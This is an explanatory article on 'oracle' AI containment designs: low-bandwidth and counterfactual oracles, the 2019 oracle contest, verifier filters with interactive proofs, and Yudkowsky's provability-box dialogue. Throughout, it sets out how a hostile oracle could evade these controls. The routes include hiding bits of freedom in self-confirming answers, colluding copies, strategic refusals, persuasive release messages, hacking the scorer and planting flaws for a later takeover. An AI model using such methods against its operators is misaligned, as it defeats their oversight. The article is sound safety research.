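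This formula corresponds to a slightly different question from the one in words. Suppose one of a thousand companies is certain to come 100th, while another has a 60% chance of coming first and a 40% chance of coming last. The oracle's expected reward is 0.90 for naming the first company and 0.60 for naming the second, so it prefers the first, which has no chance of being the best performer. An operator who wants the company most likely to come first should set the reward to 1 for first place and 0 otherwise.

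The operator may not have to state the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke think a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what the operator wants, so the operator could use goals that people can recognise but not define. The drawback is that such an oracle would aim at whatever the judges will like.

The reward must also be episodic, so that the oracle optimizes only for its score on the current question. An episode begins when the operator asks the question and ends when the operator scores the answer. An oracle that also optimized for later scores could give a series of individually harmless answers that together led to its release.

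### Answers that make themselves true

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before anyone knows the outcome, so the answer can change the outcome. If investors hear that an oracle has picked a company, they may buy its shares and push up the price, making the oracle right partly because it answered.

People can make even an arbitrary prediction come true. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* describes a 2026 experiment in which participants chose five times between taking one box and taking two. After each round, they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the result. The AI followed a fixed policy and did not learn. Its accuracy still rose significantly over the five rounds when it always predicted two boxes, because participants adapted to it, but stayed about the same when it always predicted one. Someone who saw only the rising accuracy might conclude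 that the AI was getting better at predicting people's choices.

Self-confirming answers can also let an oracle choose among several correct answers. Suppose 26 companies would make profits of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25 if the oracle gave no answer, and naming a company raises its profit by 30%. The operator asks which company will make the largest profit. The company that would have made 25 is a correct answer, but so is the one that would have made 20, because it makes 26 once the oracle has named it. Six of the 26 answers would be correct if the oracle gave them. The oracle gets the maximum score for any of the six, so it has log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of freedom to use for a purpose of its own. The operator can't detect this by checking whether the oracle's answers are right.

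Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if answering it does not change which answer is best:

arg max E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = arg max E[R(o′)].

The left side is the answer o′ on the list with the highest expected reward if the oracle stays silent, and the right side is the one with the highest expected reward if it does not. The symbol ∅ is a blank answer. The question would meet this condition if naming a company raised its profit by only 4%. Naming the leader would still raise its profit from 25 to 26, but the oracle could not put any other company ahead by naming it.

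The best questions are about facts that the answer can't affect, such as whether an earthquake will strike a certain city. The worst are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by announcing it, because its answer then determines the outcome instead of predicting it.

### Two safe answers that are dangerous together

Suppose the operator is confident that no five-bit message is dangerous, but wants to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider using two oracles, one for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle picks from 32 harmless five-bit messages, but the operator reads one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and checking the halves separately doesn't show that the combinations are safe. If just one combination would lead people to release both oracles, each can supply its half and expect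 the other to do the same, since both would gain.

The operator can prevent this by checking the first half of the message and rewarding the first oracle before starting the second. Suppose a plant has 32 buildings with 32 pumps in each, and one pump is faulty. The first oracle names a building, and an engineer confirms from its pressure gauge that the fault is there. The operator rewards the oracle, shuts it down and asks a new one which of the building's pumps to replace. The first oracle can earn its reward only by naming the right building, and its episode ends before the second half of the message exists.

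If the building has no gauge, the operator may have to replace the pump to find out whether either half was right. Both oracles are then scored only after somebody has read the whole message, and they can again gain by colluding. The best questions for low-bandwidth oracles therefore break down into small steps that the operator can check one at a time.

### Forecasts for a world in which nobody reads them

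The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length because the operator arranges that a dangerous answer earns it nothing. A random device decides whether people will see each answer. Usually they will, and the operator shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before reading the answer. Occasionally there is an erasure event, in which the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The oracle gains nothing by writing a message that persuades a reader to release it, since either nobody reads the message or the oracle has already received its zero.

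It takes only a little algebra to see what such an oracle will report. Let F be the quantity the operator asks about, such as a company's profit, and let o be the forecast. If the score after an erasure is −(F − o)², the expected reward is

−P(erasure) × E[(F − o)² | erasure].

The probability of erasure is a constant, so the oracle does best by minimising the other factor, the expected squared error when nobody reads the forecast. This factor equals

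Var(F | erasure) + (E(F | erasure) − o)².

The oracle can't change the variance, because a forecast that nobody reads has no effect on F. It can reduce the other term to zero by reporting o = E(F | erasure), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke write this as E(F|E), where the second E is the erasure event. The same result holds for any proper scoring rule, one under which the best forecast is the true expected value.

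The quality of the answers that people read therefore depends on how well the unread answers are scored. An oracle asked whether a medical treatment works has a reason to answer well only if doctors will test the treatment if its answer is erased. The operator can ask for a long report, or for many forecasts at once, but only on questions that an automatic system can score.

The operator must also not ask again after an erasure. If the operator would ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle forecasts a world where people have read the second one's answer, so its forecast may still be self-confirming. In *Oracle paper*, a forum discussion of the work, a reader suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers would also go unread. Armstrong replied that its forecasts would then describe a very unlikely world with a very frustrated operator. If erasures happen 1%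 of the time and the operator asks three times, all three answers are erased in one case in a million.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. When nobody saw the forecasts, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When people saw a forecast, the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the oracle's forecast. The network learned only from cases where the forecast was erased before anyone read it. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not in the cases where people read the forecast.

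For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the results are:

| Forecast that people read | Profit that follows |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 0 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 11.4 |

The counterfactual forecast is 6, and the profit is then 7.8. The only forecast that comes true once people have read it is 10.5, the solution of x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x. A forecasting system could reach this number without any aim of its own. If engineers started it at 6 and repeatedly replaced its forecast with the latest result, it would forecast 7.8, then 8.9, then 9.5, and so on towards 10.5.

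Under these rules, a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle would always forecast 23% less than the profit that followed. An operator who knew the rules could correct the forecast by multiplying it by 1.3, but real operators seldom know how readers will react. The forecast is most useful to someone who reads it privately and does little that could affect the company, because events then stay close to what they would have been if nobody had read it.

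Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world", since the operator always intended to read it. The operator could instead ask for a self-confirming answer, but there may be several. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if the oracle announced it, so the oracle would be making a decision about her future by choosing one.

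Heitzig would have the oracle report the smallest set of probabilities that consists of exactly the results that could follow if readers acted on any part of it. In simple cases this is the range from the forecast that nobody reads to the self-confirming forecast that repeated questioning would lead to. For the company above, the same approach would give a range of 6 to 10.5, if people react to a range as they would to some number within it. The oracle then has no choice about what to answer, but the operator learns less, and the oracle must be able to predict how people would react to every answer it might give.

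### The $1,000 contest

Both designs rule out most conversation with the oracle, so it was unclear what anyone could usefully ask. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes, with $350 for the best question for each design and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entrants had until 31 August 2019, and they had to specify the type of oracle, how long an episode would last, and how the operator would work out the score by the end of it. The oracle would run only once per episode, and anyone who wanted to use several oracles had to justify it.

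These rules excluded many of the questions people most wanted to ask. One entrant proposed "Can we trust you?", and Armstrong replied that a low-bandwidth question needs a list of possible answers and a way to check them. Another wanted to ask whether to release a second AI that people already believed to be aligned. A critic objected to treating the oracle as "an FAI with a bad output cable", meaning a friendly AI that merely communicates poorly. Nobody had an obvious way to reward the oracle for judging the second AI correctly, so people had no reason to expect it to.

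Armstrong's own example involved a question that is hard to score. Suppose an operator can fund a few of a million AI safety projects and asks the oracle to pick one. Funding only the oracle's pick would leave nothing to compare it with, so the operator also funds a random project, judges both after a year, and rewards the oracle if its pick did better. With a counterfactual oracle, the operator promises to fund two random projects after an erasure and compare them.

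The low-bandwidth oracle does best by naming the project most likely to beat a random rival, so a single answer can carry up to 20 bits of advice. The operator needs longer to find out whether the advice is good, because an oracle that picked at random would still win half the time. Ten wins in a row would be convincing, since a random oracle would manage that only once in 1,024 attempts, but at one comparison a year this would take a decade.

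Judges may also favour a project because they know that the oracle picked it. To prevent this, one entrant proposed having the oracle rank a million experiments and keeping the ranking secret. A program picks three of the experiments at random, people carry them out, and independent experts rank the three by how much they learned from each. The oracle scores only if its ranking of the three agrees with the experts'. After the judging is over, the program reveals the oracle's top ten in random order, along with which of the three the oracle ranked highest and lowest, and deletes the rest of the ranking. This gives the operator about 180 bits of advice.

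Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, won the counterfactual prize for a group of entries that used the oracle to get the results of human work early. One asked it to predict the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for safety research, during some future period, so that researchers could learn the ideas sooner. After an erasure, a program would compare the prediction with the highest-rated posts that people had actually written. The predicted ideas should be no more dangerous than what people would have written anyway, though they would be no better.

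Two entries shared the low-bandwidth prize. Dai's entry asked where to find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody was committing or planning. The list of possible answers combined every location on Earth with places to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators would search the place, search the suspects more thoroughly if they found enough evidence, and reward the oracle according to the seriousness of the crime. Dai suggested that this could support a "minimally intrusive police state". The oracle's answer doesn't affect whether the evidence is there, so the question is unlikely to be self-confirming. But the list is long. If the world's land is divided into ten-metre squares with ten places to look in each, an answer takes about 44 bits.

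The other winner, William_S, proposed asking the oracle to criticise a plan for building an aligned AI. People would list possible problems with the plan, and the oracle would pick one. They would then think for a while about that problem and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its pick had been more useful to think about. With 200 problems on the list, the answer takes less than eight bits. It can't mislead people with a clever argument because it contains no argument, but it could still draw their attention away from the flaw that matters. An entrant with a similar idea admitted that this kind of reward favours apparent over actual insight.

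### Objections to the two designs

The largest of the smaller awards, $150, went to a contributor called cousin_it for finding a flaw in their own proposal. Cousin_it had suggested that the operator promise that, if nobody had seen the oracle's answer after a week, they would write a message to their past self. The operator would then ask the oracle to predict that message. But a hostile AI might take over during the week and write the message itself. The oracle would predict this message accurately, and the operator would read it. If the chance of a takeover is 1%, roughly 1% of the messages would come from the hostile AI.

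The danger grows when many people use oracles whose forecasts cover overlapping periods. A message from a hostile AI years in the future could appear in one oracle's forecast, then in an earlier oracle's forecast of a world containing that forecast, and so on back to the present. Dai's winning entry is open to the same attack, since an AI might write some of the future posts. He suggested predicting posts on a private forum used only by a safety team.

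Other contributors offered two partial replies. One was that a hostile AI would have to spend effort on a message that affects only another world, since nobody reads the oracle's answer in the world where the AI writes it. The other was that the operator could stop using oracles for a week whenever a one-week oracle had an erasure, and buy insurance to cover the cost. Cousin_it agreed that this pause would break the chain, but pointed out that a hostile AI could still send a message back one step.

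Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder version of the problem. Suppose an oracle must choose between two plans, one of which would stop a hostile AI that is willing to give the oracle a perfect score. The oracle then has a reason to recommend the other plan.

Dai raised further objections in September 2019. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, he argued that the counterfactual oracle is close to supervised learning, in which a system learns by comparing its outputs with correct answers it had no part in producing. Armstrong had already concluded, in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), that the design could work with a plain predictor and no reward function. Unlike ordinary training, the design randomly selects which answers to train on after the system has given them. Paul Christiano had proposed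 the same step in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the system can't tell which answers will be used for training, it can't behave well only in those cases.

A commenter on Dai's post noted that this protection may fail if several groups build oracles independently. Suppose two investment firms each have an oracle, and each oracle's forecast has a separate 1% chance of being erased before anyone reads it. When the first firm's forecast is erased, the second firm's will still be read 99% of the time and may move the market. Each oracle would then learn from outcomes that the other had influenced.

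Dai's list of unsolved problems also included inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on. A reader of *Oracle paper* had asked why an oracle would not answer every question with the same persuasive message until somebody read it. Armstrong replied that the oracle's reward ends with the episode, before anyone reads the answer. The reader asked whether this simply assumed that the AI would "play nice", and Armstrong answered that designers choose the reward and can train the oracle episode by episode. But a system that cares only about the present episode and one that also cares about later episodes could behave identically throughout training. For reasons like these, Dai thought it wrong or misleading to call the two designs safe.

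The researcher Alex Turner doubted the scoring system as well. A physical machine computes the score, and an oracle clever enough to manipulate people might also manipulate the machine. Making the machine hard to hack is much the same problem as building a secure box. Christiano replied that ordinary training would not push a system to hack the machine, and that Turner's worry was an inner alignment problem.

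More recent work tries to keep the system from developing aims. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed collection of statements, so that the effects of its released answers never influence its training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this is unlikely to produce a predictor that does serious harm with its safeguards in place. One assumption is that dangerous predictors are very rare among those that training could produce. The proof does not cover honest mistakes, or people who use accurate answers to do harm.

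### How long a safe message could be

An operator who limits the length of answers needs some idea of how long a message must be to become dangerous, but the evidence gives only a very wide range. It is hard to see how a single yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit, could persuade anyone to release an AI. A gatekeeper who gave in during a game like Yudkowsky's said the conversation ran to about 14,000 words, or 140,000 bits at roughly ten bits per English word. The threshold should therefore lie between 1 and 140,000 bits.

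Neither figure gives an operator much guidance. The upper one comes from one person's estimate of one conversation, and it presumably includes the gatekeeper's own words. The persuader was human, and a more capable AI might need only a small fraction of that length. The lower figure holds only if nothing dangerous depends on the answer. If the question is whether to release another AI, a one-bit "yes" leads directly to a release.

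An answer's length matters less than what the operator will do with it and how much freedom the oracle has in choosing it. An oracle that forecast rain or no rain 140,000 times would have little room for a hidden message if it had to be right almost every time, because the operator would soon see its errors. Limiting the length of each answer also doesn't limit the total, since an operator who received 55 bits a day would receive 140,000 bits in about seven years.

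One contest entry proposed asking the oracle how many bits it would need to do significant harm, but a malevolent oracle would have an incentive to name a high number.

### Writing a good list

A short answer can be very useful if the operator has already written down most of the information. Suppose scientists describe 200 promising lines of research and ask the oracle which ten deserve more money. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten from 200, so the answer takes 55 bits. That is not enough to write a ten-word sentence in ordinary English, but it could direct years of work.

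As with the two prime factors, the operator should also fix the order of the ten choices, which could otherwise carry another 22 bits.

Medicine offers an example with an even shorter answer. Researchers have ten candidate vaccines and could give the second dose anywhere from one to twelve weeks after the first. They ask which combination would best protect people over the following year. There are 120 combinations, so the answer takes about seven bits. Testing every combination would be very expensive, but one clinical trial can test the oracle's choice, perhaps alongside the researchers' own favourite. If the oracle is hostile or wrong, the trial should reveal this before most people receive the vaccine, and the researchers would mainly lose the money and time they spent on the trial.

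Similarly, another of Dai's entries asked for the most serious bug in a program, chosen from a list that paired each place in the code with each of a few types of bug. For a million lines and four types, an answer takes 22 bits, and experts need to examine only one line.

Even a yes-or-no answer can carry information about a probability if the operator chooses the reward carefully. For questions about natural disasters, one entrant proposed paying the oracle 1/p − 1 if it answers "yes" and the disaster happens, −1 if it answers "yes" and the disaster does not happen, and nothing if it answers "no". If the true probability is q, the expected reward for "yes" is

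q(1/p − 1) − (1 − q) = q/p − 1,

which is positive only when q is greater than p. With p set at 10%, a correct warning earns 9 and a false alarm costs 1, so the oracle answers "yes" whenever the risk is above 10%. The operator can set p at the level of risk that would justify an evacuation.

An oracle that chooses from a list can only pick ideas that people have already had. If all ten vaccines are poor, even an honest and perfectly informed oracle can only name the least bad one. The operator should therefore add "none of these" to the list, which hardly lengthens the answer and can save the cost of a pointless trial.

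## Getting a long proof out of yes-or-no answers

An oracle that chooses from a list can't supply a proof that nobody has thought of. An operator can still get one from yes-or-no answers, as long as a program can check the finished proof. The method comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. It relies on the result that anyone who can learn whether a solution exists can also find one.

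### Finding a solution one digit at a time

Take a plant with four valves. The operator writes each possible setting as four binary digits, with 1 for an open valve and 0 for a closed one. Under the safety rules, valve 1 must be open, and so must exactly one of valves 3 and 4. The operator wants a setting that satisfies the rules, but asks only whether one exists with a particular beginning:

| Question | Answer | What the operator concludes |
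|---|---|---|
| Is there a solution? | Yes | There is something to find |
| Does one begin with 0? | No | The first digit is 1 |
| Does one begin with 10? | Yes | The second digit can be 0 |
| Does one begin with 100? | Yes | The third digit can be 0 |
| Is 1000 a solution? | No | The solution is 1001 |

A "no" is as useful as a "yes" here, since a solution that can't continue with 0 must continue with 1. The general procedure in Bun's *Lecture Notes 4* (2023) takes n + 1 questions to find a solution of n digits. The settings 1010, 1101 and 1110 also satisfy the rules, but the procedure always finds the first solution in numerical order.

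Anyone could try all 16 settings by hand, but 100 digits give about 10³⁰ candidates, far too many to test one at a time. The procedure still needs only 101 questions. According to *Intrinsic Information Flow in Structureless NP Search* (2026), each test of a single candidate provides at most on the order of N/2^N bits about an N-digit solution, or roughly 10⁻²⁸ bits for 100 digits. A question about how a solution begins can provide far more because it covers a vast number of candidates at once.

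The operator has to wait for each answer before asking the next question. Asking about the four digits separately would fail, because there is a solution whose second digit is 0, one whose third is 0 and one whose fourth is 0, but no solution has all three. Combining those answers gives 1000, which leaves valves 3 and 4 both closed. Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe (2016) proved in *The Query Complexity of Witness Finding* that, for a solution with n digits, a fixed list of questions of this kind must grow in proportion to n². If an oracle took a week to reply, finding a 1,000-digit solution would take 19 years one question at a time, or a week with a list of roughly a million questions. When there is only one solution, a fixed list of n questions is enough, because the digits can't come from different solutions.

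The operator also has to ask the right kind of question. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can quickly check a proof of "yes". For the hardest problems in this class, the NP-complete ones, *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) shows that answers to the original type of question are always enough to find a solution. Factoring seems to be different, because a computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number has factors without finding any of them. But an operator who can choose the question can ask whether the number has a prime factor that begins with certain digits, and the procedure then works as before.

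### Christiano's untrusted answerer

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano applied this procedure to an oracle that wants to harm the people questioning it. The oracle sends its proof to a verifier program, called a filter, which tells the operator only whether the proof succeeded. A new copy of the oracle handles each question, and the operator rewards copies that succeed and punishes those that fail.

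The operator first asks for a proof one digit long, then for one two digits long, and so on until a copy succeeds. The operator then finds the digits one at a time. This takes about two questions per digit, so a proof of ten million digits would need about 20 million questions. With Christiano's fixed ten-minute wait for each answer, the process would take about 380 years.

In the games with lies, either answer could be false, but here only a "no" can be misleading, because the filter reports success only after checking a proof. A "yes" can be trusted only if the filter has no errors that a hostile oracle could exploit. One commenter argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a filter. Others replied that the theorem limits which statements a system can prove or disprove, whereas checking an existing proof is almost trivial. Another commenter estimated that very good code contains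 about one error per 10,000 lines, and thought a proof checker could be much shorter than that.

### Eighty questions and one long message

Christiano also described a version that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. Finding the proof's length by binary search takes half of them, since log₂ 10¹² is about 40.

There may be an enormous number of valid proofs of that length. To get down to one, the operator adds random constraints, a technique that Valiant and Vazirani used in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (1986). Each constraint can pick some of the digits at random and require that the number of 1s among them be even, or that it be odd. About half of the proofs satisfy any one constraint, so if there are N proofs to begin with, about N/2^k of them satisfy k constraints. Two constraints are enough for the valves:

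| Constraint added | Settings that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 1001, 1010, 1101, 1110 |
| An odd number of 1s among digits 2 and 4 | 1001, 1110 |
| An even number of 1s among digits 1 and 3 | 1110 |

The operator doesn't know N, so doesn't know how many constraints to add. Bun shows in *Lecture Notes 18* (2023) that a suitable number has at least a 1/8 chance of leaving exactly one solution. An operator who guessed the number at random would be guaranteed only a 1/(8n) chance, which is one in eight trillion for this proof. Instead of guessing, the operator can use the oracle to find the largest number of constraints that some proof can satisfy. This takes a second binary search of about 40 questions, starting with whether any proof satisfies the first half-trillion constraints.

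One or two proofs usually remain at that point. The operator can ask a copy to submit two different proofs, and draw new constraints if the copy succeeds. Otherwise, the last copy submits the remaining proof and the filter releases it in full.

This last message is a trillion digits long. It has to be, because 80 yes-or-no answers carry at most 80 bits and can't spell out the proof. The constraints have reduced the oracle's freedom of choice without narrowing its bandwidth at all:

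| Way to get a trillion-digit proof | Questions | Time at ten minutes each | Longest message the operator reads | Freedom of choice if the oracle never withholds a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for it outright | 1 | 10 minutes | a trillion digits | log₂ of the number of valid proofs |
| Ask for one digit at a time | about 2 trillion | about 38 million years | 1 bit | 0 |
| Add random constraints | about 80 | about 13 hours | a trillion digits | 0 |

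Narrow bandwidth limits what an answer can contain, even if the oracle chooses it freely. Removing the oracle's choice prevents it from using a long answer for its own purposes. If one valid proof in a million contains a harmful hidden message, an oracle that can choose will send that proof, while random constraints will select it about one time in a million. Random constraints offer no protection when nearly every solution is harmful. Christiano's example is that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity, in which case a cure selected at random probably would too.

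### Checking a "no"

The zeros in the table assume that the oracle submits a proof whenever it can. In the valve example, an oracle that wanted the operator to use 1101 could submit nothing when asked for a solution beginning with 10. The operator would conclude that the second digit was 1, and honest answers to the remaining questions would then lead to 1101. The oracle could steer the operator to any of the four solutions with at most two such refusals, so it would regain both bits of freedom.

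The 80-question version is more vulnerable to manipulation by the oracle. If the oracle pretends that no proof can satisfy the last ten constraints, the operator stops ten constraints early and about a thousand proofs remain. If it refuses every question about constraints, the operator may release a proof the oracle chose from all the valid ones. About 40 refusals would then let the oracle freely choose a trillion-digit message. The operator can't detect this by asking for two different proofs, because the oracle can refuse that request too.

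The operator can check a "no" with an interactive proof, in which they ask the oracle a series of questions that it could not have predicted. A false claim almost certainly leads to a contradiction. *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of university notes on the subject, explains how to do this for the claim that a problem has exactly a certain number of solutions, including zero.

For the valves, the verifier first turns the safety rules into arithmetic. The formula

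F(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = x₁(x₃ + x₄ − 2x₃x₄)

equals 1 for every setting that satisfies the rules and 0 for every other. The number of solutions is therefore the sum of F over all 16 settings, which is 4. A verifier could add up 16 numbers without help but not 2¹⁰⁰ of them, so it leaves the adding to the oracle and checks the result.

Suppose the oracle claims the sum is 5. The verifier asks it to add up F over the last three digits and give the result as a formula in the first digit, t. The correct formula is 4t. Its values at t = 0 and t = 1 add up to 4, so sending it would expose the false claim. The oracle has to send a different formula, such as 5t, whose values add up to 5.

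The verifier then picks a random number r, puts it in place of the first digit, and asks the oracle to show that the remaining sum is 5r. The true sum is 4r. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so unless the oracle is lucky, it must now defend another false claim, about three digits instead of four. This continues until the verifier can do the remaining arithmetic itself and finds the mismatch. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime near a billion, the oracle's chance of going undetected is at most about four in a billion. The verifier must choose r after receiving the formula, because an oracle that knew r in advance could send a false formula that is correct at r.

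With this method, the operator can require proof that no solution begins with 10 before moving on to 11, or proof that exactly one solution satisfies the constraints before releasing it. The oracle can no longer pass off a refusal as a "no". The exchange can involve a lot of data, but only the verifier reads it, and the operator still learns only whether the proof succeeded.

The method works for much more than counting. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, researchers had reasons in 1987 to think that interactive proofs might be little more powerful than written ones. Then, on 26 December 1989, after a month of rapid progress, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. This means that the yes-or-no questions an interactive proof can settle (IP) are exactly those a computer could settle with a limited amount of memory, however long it took (PSPACE).

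An operator can check whether any design meets a precise specification, and how many do. For many games of limited length, the operator can also check whether one player can force a win. Lyuu (2006) describes a typical PSPACE question as a game of this kind, in which two players take turns setting the values in a formula and one tries to make it true. A written strategy would have to cover every reply the opponent might make, and could be far too long to read. An interactive proof can establish that a winning strategy exists without listing it.

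This may require too much work from the oracle. Shamir's theorem guarantees that a sufficiently powerful oracle could convince the verifier, but the oracle might have to add up an astronomical number of cases to do so. Christiano thought a hundred smart people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but very much doubted that they could also prove they had found the shortest proof. An oracle in the same position could submit a proof but be unable to show that no shorter one exists, so the operator would again have to accept unproved "no"s.

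### Refusals that add up to a choice

Even when interactive proofs are practical, an oracle can refuse to prove a claim, and the operator can't tell whether it was unable or unwilling. An operator who gets proofs about one design and none about the alternatives will probably build the first, so the oracle can influence a project through its refusals even if it can't choose the content of its answers. If it could have answered twenty questions, there are 2²⁰ ways to choose which ones to answer, so it has up to 20 bits of freedom.

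Christiano relied on the rewards and punishments to prevent this. Readers objected that copies of an oracle might predict one another's decisions and refuse in a pattern that served a shared purpose. He replied that he didn't mind if the copies communicated, because the punishment for refusing would be the worst outcome for each copy, and nothing the others did later could make up for it.

That reply requires an oracle with exactly those preferences. Christiano suggested one whose only goal is to have a reward button pressed before a punishment button, and thought it would be much easier to build than an AI with human values. A reader replied that keeping any goal unchanged while an AI improves itself might be the hardest part of the problem. An oracle that cared even slightly too much about the distant future might accept punishment now in exchange for influence later.

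It isn't clear what even a rational agent with known preferences would do. A commenter referred Christiano to Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In this puzzle, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and a digit of π that neither knows will decide which of them controls a universe. The winner will be able to make 10¹⁰ of what it wants or 10²⁰ of what the other wants. Before they learn the digit, both would gain by agreeing that the winner will hand over control, since a 50% chance of 10²⁰ is better than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. But once the winner knows the digit, it would do worse by keeping the agreement.

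A copy of an oracle might accept its own punishment under a bargain it would have made before it knew which question it would get, if rational agents would keep such a bargain anyway. The people who discussed the puzzle did not settle whether they would, and one changed position several times before admitting to not knowing. This is far from showing that copies would collude, but Christiano's scheme needed a guarantee that they wouldn't, and he withdrew it with the note "This scheme doesn't work at all".

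The operator has three partial remedies. The first is to ask only questions with a single acceptable answer, so that the oracle can withhold that answer by refusing but can't replace it with another. The second is to write all the questions in advance, so that refusals don't affect what is asked next, though a list that is useful whatever the answers are may be very hard to write. The third is to include problems the oracle is known to be able to solve, because a refusal on one of these would be evidence of unwillingness. But nobody knows how hard the new problems that matter most are, so a refusal on one of those could be honest.

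### Questions that no program can check

A verifier also needs a formal statement of the question. The valve rules, a theorem and some software specifications are easy to state exactly. "Is this treatment worth its side effects?" has no formal statement, and an operator who replaces it with a more precise question may get a valid proof that doesn't answer the original.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for ways around this limit. Classical interactive proofs assume a fully defined computation, so they don't work for one that consults human judgement or a database such as the web. Their example is a long AI-written legal contract, where a person would have to judge whether each passage is correct. They cite a proof that no interactive method can work for all computations of this sort. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them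 all.

Chen and colleagues do have a method for robust cases, in which the result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements are wrong. If more than 1% of the AI's reported judgements are false, 459 random spot checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one, whether the contract has ten thousand passages or a million. The full method builds on these spot checks and must also check that the AI combined the judgements correctly.

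They suggest that rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. This would help if people occasionally misread a harmless passage, but not if a single clause in a contract could give away the company. Someone would also still have to read the whole contract.

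## The provability oracle and the theorems AI proved in 2026

Even a perfect verifier needs somebody to write down exactly what it should check. Yudkowsky explored what this means for oracles in a fictional dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice makes an oracle safer one restriction at a time, until it can report only whether a statement she has chosen has a proof. Bob accepts that this might work but says it is useless.

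### From a chamber on the Moon to a single bit

Alice starts by proposing an AI that only answers questions. Bob asks how much safer that would be, because the restriction also makes the AI less useful. A genie that could build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other dangerous AIs, at least for a while, and it is harder to see how answers alone would do that. Bob thinks the restriction wouldn't be worthwhile if the oracle were only 0.01% safer than the genie. Having the oracle write the code for a genie wouldn't help, since that oracle would be no easier to build safely than the genie.

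Alice replies with stricter and stricter designs:

| Restriction | Danger that remains, according to Bob | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Seal the AI in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link | It might send signals through the radio waves that its circuits give off | Anything it could do with machines |
| Run it inside three layers of simulation and tell it nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the person who reads its answers | Help with its own hardware |
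| Tell it nothing about humans | It may work out a great deal from its own code | Questions about medicine, economics or politics |
| Allow only a few bits, released at a fixed time | It can choose the answer that helps a hostile AI | Designs and explanations |
| Allow only proofs of a statement chosen in advance, and report only whether the proof is valid | None that he names | The proof, and every question that has no formal statement |

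Alice wants to ask the oracle which of two policies would be better for getting the world safely through the development of AI. Bob objects even to a few bits of output, because the oracle could pick the policy that favours some hostile future AI. Alice doubts that it could cooperate with an AI that doesn't exist yet, but Bob is sure it could.

The last design uses a verifier like Christiano's filter. It outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the verifier, and nobody ever reads the proof. The proof must start from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a short list of assumptions about sets from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

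As with the filter, only a 0 can mislead the operator. It may mean that the statement is false, that it is true but ZF can't prove it, that the proof was too hard to find, or that the oracle refused. The operator can learn more by running a second box on the statement's negation. If ZF is consistent, at most one of the boxes can output 1, and two 0s leave the question open.

### Why Bob calls the box useless

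Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that the box could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years, and he grants that some fields would be decades ahead. But he speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, and he thinks the box would have advanced its research by only a week or a month. Its researchers have almost never been stuck on whether an exact statement was provable, or at least not for more than about seven days. Most of their work is thinking up the theorems.

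Counting the possible statements shows how large a share of the work Bob means. A statement of 200 symbols, drawn from a set of 50, is one of about 10³⁴⁰ possibilities, and nearly all of them are nonsense or of no interest to anyone. The operator has to find the right one before the box can add its single bit. Extracting the whole proof digit by digit wouldn't change this, because that also starts from a statement.

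Alice then proposes letting the oracle suggest theorems as well. For example, it could outline a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors and justify trusting them. Bob replies that this would let the oracle send people a lot of information and influence how they design future AIs. The oracle could hide a flaw in its outline, perhaps one that makes the new AI vulnerable to blackmail, and later use it to take over.

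Bob's estimate of a week or a month is a guess about one small institute whose main problem was finding the right concepts. A box like Alice's would be more useful in a field that already has precise conjectures, because people there have done much of the work of choosing statements. Bob's argument also doesn't settle whether people could write down valuable statements if they tried harder.

### The case for an AI that only does mathematics

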